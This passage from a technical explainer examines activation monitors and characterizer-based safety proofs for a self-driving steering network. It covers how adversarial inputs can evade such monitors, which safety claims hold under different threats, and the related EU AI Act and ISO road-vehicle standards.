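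Within the box, the leftmost angle for a reported right-hand bend is 40 · (0.3 − 0.5) = −8 degrees. The network therefore never steers far left when the monitor accepts the input and the characterizer reports a right-hand bend. The proof needs the box, because otherwise l could be 1.5 and the angle −48 degrees.

The table shows what can happen with a photograph of a right-hand bend and three altered versions of it.

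| Image | (r, l) | Monitor | Characterizer reports right-hand bend | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.5, 0.1) | accepts | yes | 16° right |
| Altered version 1 | (0.4, 0.9) | rejects | yes | 20° left |
| Altered version 2 | (0.3, 0.5) | accepts | yes | 8° left |
| Altered version 3 | (0.1, 0.45) | accepts | no | 14° left |

All four results are consistent with the proof. In version 3, the car steers far left in a right-hand bend and the monitor gives no warning. The proven property doesn't cover this case because the attack has also changed the characterizer's output.

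### What the proof leaves open

The proof applies to the real road only if the characterizer recognises right-hand bends correctly. Cheng and colleagues assume perfect generalization, which means that a characterizer with no errors on the training images also makes none on any other input.

An attacker can try to break this assumption. Sabour and colleagues showed that a slightly altered photograph can have nearly the same late-layer activations as an unrelated one. Their experiments didn't include road images, but the same attack on a driving network would give an image of a right-hand bend nearly the same activations as an image of a left-hand bend. If the activations matched exactly, no characterizer that reads only this layer could distinguish the two images.

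Cheng and colleagues also consider a characterizer that makes mistakes. Let q be the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the characterizer fails to report it. They claim the guarantee with probability 1 − q, provided the network's output was safe for all the training images of bends that the characterizer missed. This may be reasonable for ordinary driving, but an attacker can choose images that the characterizer gets wrong, so a value of q measured on ordinary images doesn't limit how often the attacker succeeds.

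Some properties of the scene can't be expressed this way. Cheng and colleagues tried to train a characterizer to recognise traffic in adjacent lanes, but it did hardly better than chance. They explain that a network tends to discard information it doesn't need for its output, so its late layers may contain little about those vehicles.

The method may also fail to prove a property that engineers want. Cheng and colleagues couldn't prove that the Audi network never steers straight ahead in a reported right-hand bend, and they suspected a limitation of the network itself. The proof also fails in the simplified example, because the vector (0.4, 0.4) is inside the box and gives an angle of 0 degrees.

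A property that doesn't mention the scene needs no characterizer. In the example, every accepted input produces an angle between 20 degrees left and 24 degrees right. This limit holds against any attack that only changes the input, but an engineer could enforce it more simply by restricting the steering command. The car could also compare the characterizer's output with the steering angle while driving and reject any contradiction. With a proof, engineers know before deployment that accepted inputs will never cause such a contradiction. Both the check and the proof still rely on the characterizer to describe the road correctly.

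### Uses that don't require resistance to attack

A monitor can be useful even if an informed attacker can evade it. One of its original purposes was to detect changes in road conditions. A clear rise in the number of warnings is enough for that, so the monitor doesn't have to catch every error.

The monitor can also help engineers define the conditions in which a system is intended to operate, called the operational design domain. According to the 2023 tutorial, engineers often can't describe this domain completely and define it partly through the data they collect. They can compare new inputs with a record of training activations. The Audi data came from one section of the German A9 motorway, with different weather conditions and lanes. If the monitor gave many warnings on another road, this could show that the data was too narrow, even if the network's answers were correct.

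Such a claim still needs good evidence. Cheng and colleagues criticise the lack of a rigorous method for designing and testing these monitors. They give their own tutorial as a bad example because it tested a digit classifier with only one kind of unfamiliar input, pictures of clothes.

How much these attacks matter depends on who can reach the system. Most published joint attacks assume the attacker can set individual pixel values. Someone who uploads photographs to an online identity check may be able to do this and try again after each rejection. Someone beside a road can put a sticker on a sign but can't directly control the pixels in a passing car's camera, and the distance and lighting change from frame to frame. Outsiders may have no access to an inspection camera inside a closed factory.

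A safety argument can rely on attackers having restricted access, but it then needs evidence for the restriction, such as physical security or a limit on repeated attempts. It also needs a suitable model of the attack. For example, a proof for small changes to each pixel wouldn't cover a sticker, which can completely change a small area of the image.

### Which claims hold against which threat

The table compares claims under three kinds of threat. Both types of attacker can change the input but not the network, the monitor or its record.

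| Claim | Accidental errors and unfamiliar inputs | Attacker who doesn't know about the monitor | Attacker who knows about the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning means that the activation is outside the abstraction | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Every accepted input has the output property proved for the abstraction | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| No accepted error exists within a stated budget of a particular image | Holds if proved | Holds if proved | Holds if proved |
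| The characterizer describes the actual scene correctly | Supported by test data, with an error rate | Needs tests with such attacks | Not supported by ordinary tests |
| The miss rate is below a measured value | Holds if operation resembles the test | Applies only to attacks like those tested | Not supported |
| The false alarm rate is below a measured value | Holds if operation resembles the test | Uncertain, since altered images can cause warnings | Not supported, since the attacker can force rejections |
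| An increase in warnings reveals changed conditions | Plausible if the change affects the watched layer | Plausible, but the attack may be the cause | Unreliable, since the attacker can avoid or cause warnings |

An attacker's ignorance of the monitor is a weak basis for a safety claim. Detectors differ widely in how many attacks they catch when the attacker doesn't know about them, so each monitor needs its own test against such attacks. The test result also becomes less relevant if the attacker learns about the monitor or builds a similar one.

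"The monitor detects adversarial inputs" is too broad a claim. A better claim would include the network, data, attacks, perturbation budget, detection rate and false alarm rate, and whether the attacks were designed to evade the monitor. If engineers tested the monitor only on unfamiliar objects, they should claim only that it detects some unfamiliar objects.

### Legal requirements in the European Union

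Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change their use, outputs or performance (European Commission, *Article 15*). Where appropriate, the technical solutions must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples.

The article doesn't mention activation monitors or set a required detection rate. A monitor could be one of the measures for detecting attacks, but testing it on unfamiliar objects wouldn't show that it detects attacks. Since the duty covers a system's performance as well as its outputs, a provider should also consider attacks that make the monitor reject inputs.

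Article 15(4) covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. A novelty monitor that activates a backup fits this provision better. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets both the robustness and cybersecurity requirements as demanding resilience against disruptions to performance.

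These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I

In general, a system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

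The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, its system is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared and the others were still in development.

Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft. Motor vehicles and civil aviation are both in Section B of Annex I (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart*, 2025), and only a few other articles apply to high-risk AI related to products in that section (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*, as amended). The 2026 regulation requires future EU aviation rules on AI safety components to take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15, into account. It also moved machinery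 to Section B and instructed the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Standards for road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It addresses the risk of unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by, among other things, inadequate AI outputs. It also describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. The document covers machine learning in general and doesn't detail specific methods such as deep neural networks.

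The trade publication All About Industries lists runtime safeguards and operational monitoring among the evidence for a safety case under ISO/PAS 8800, alongside requirements, architecture, data sets and test results. An activation monitor could provide part of that evidence, but the manufacturer would still have to show which errors the monitor detects and how the vehicle responds.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle function is inadequate for a situation even though nothing has broken. An unfamiliar object that a camera network misclassifies is a typical case, and a novelty monitor may help with it. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so a manufacturer has to address deliberate attacks separately.
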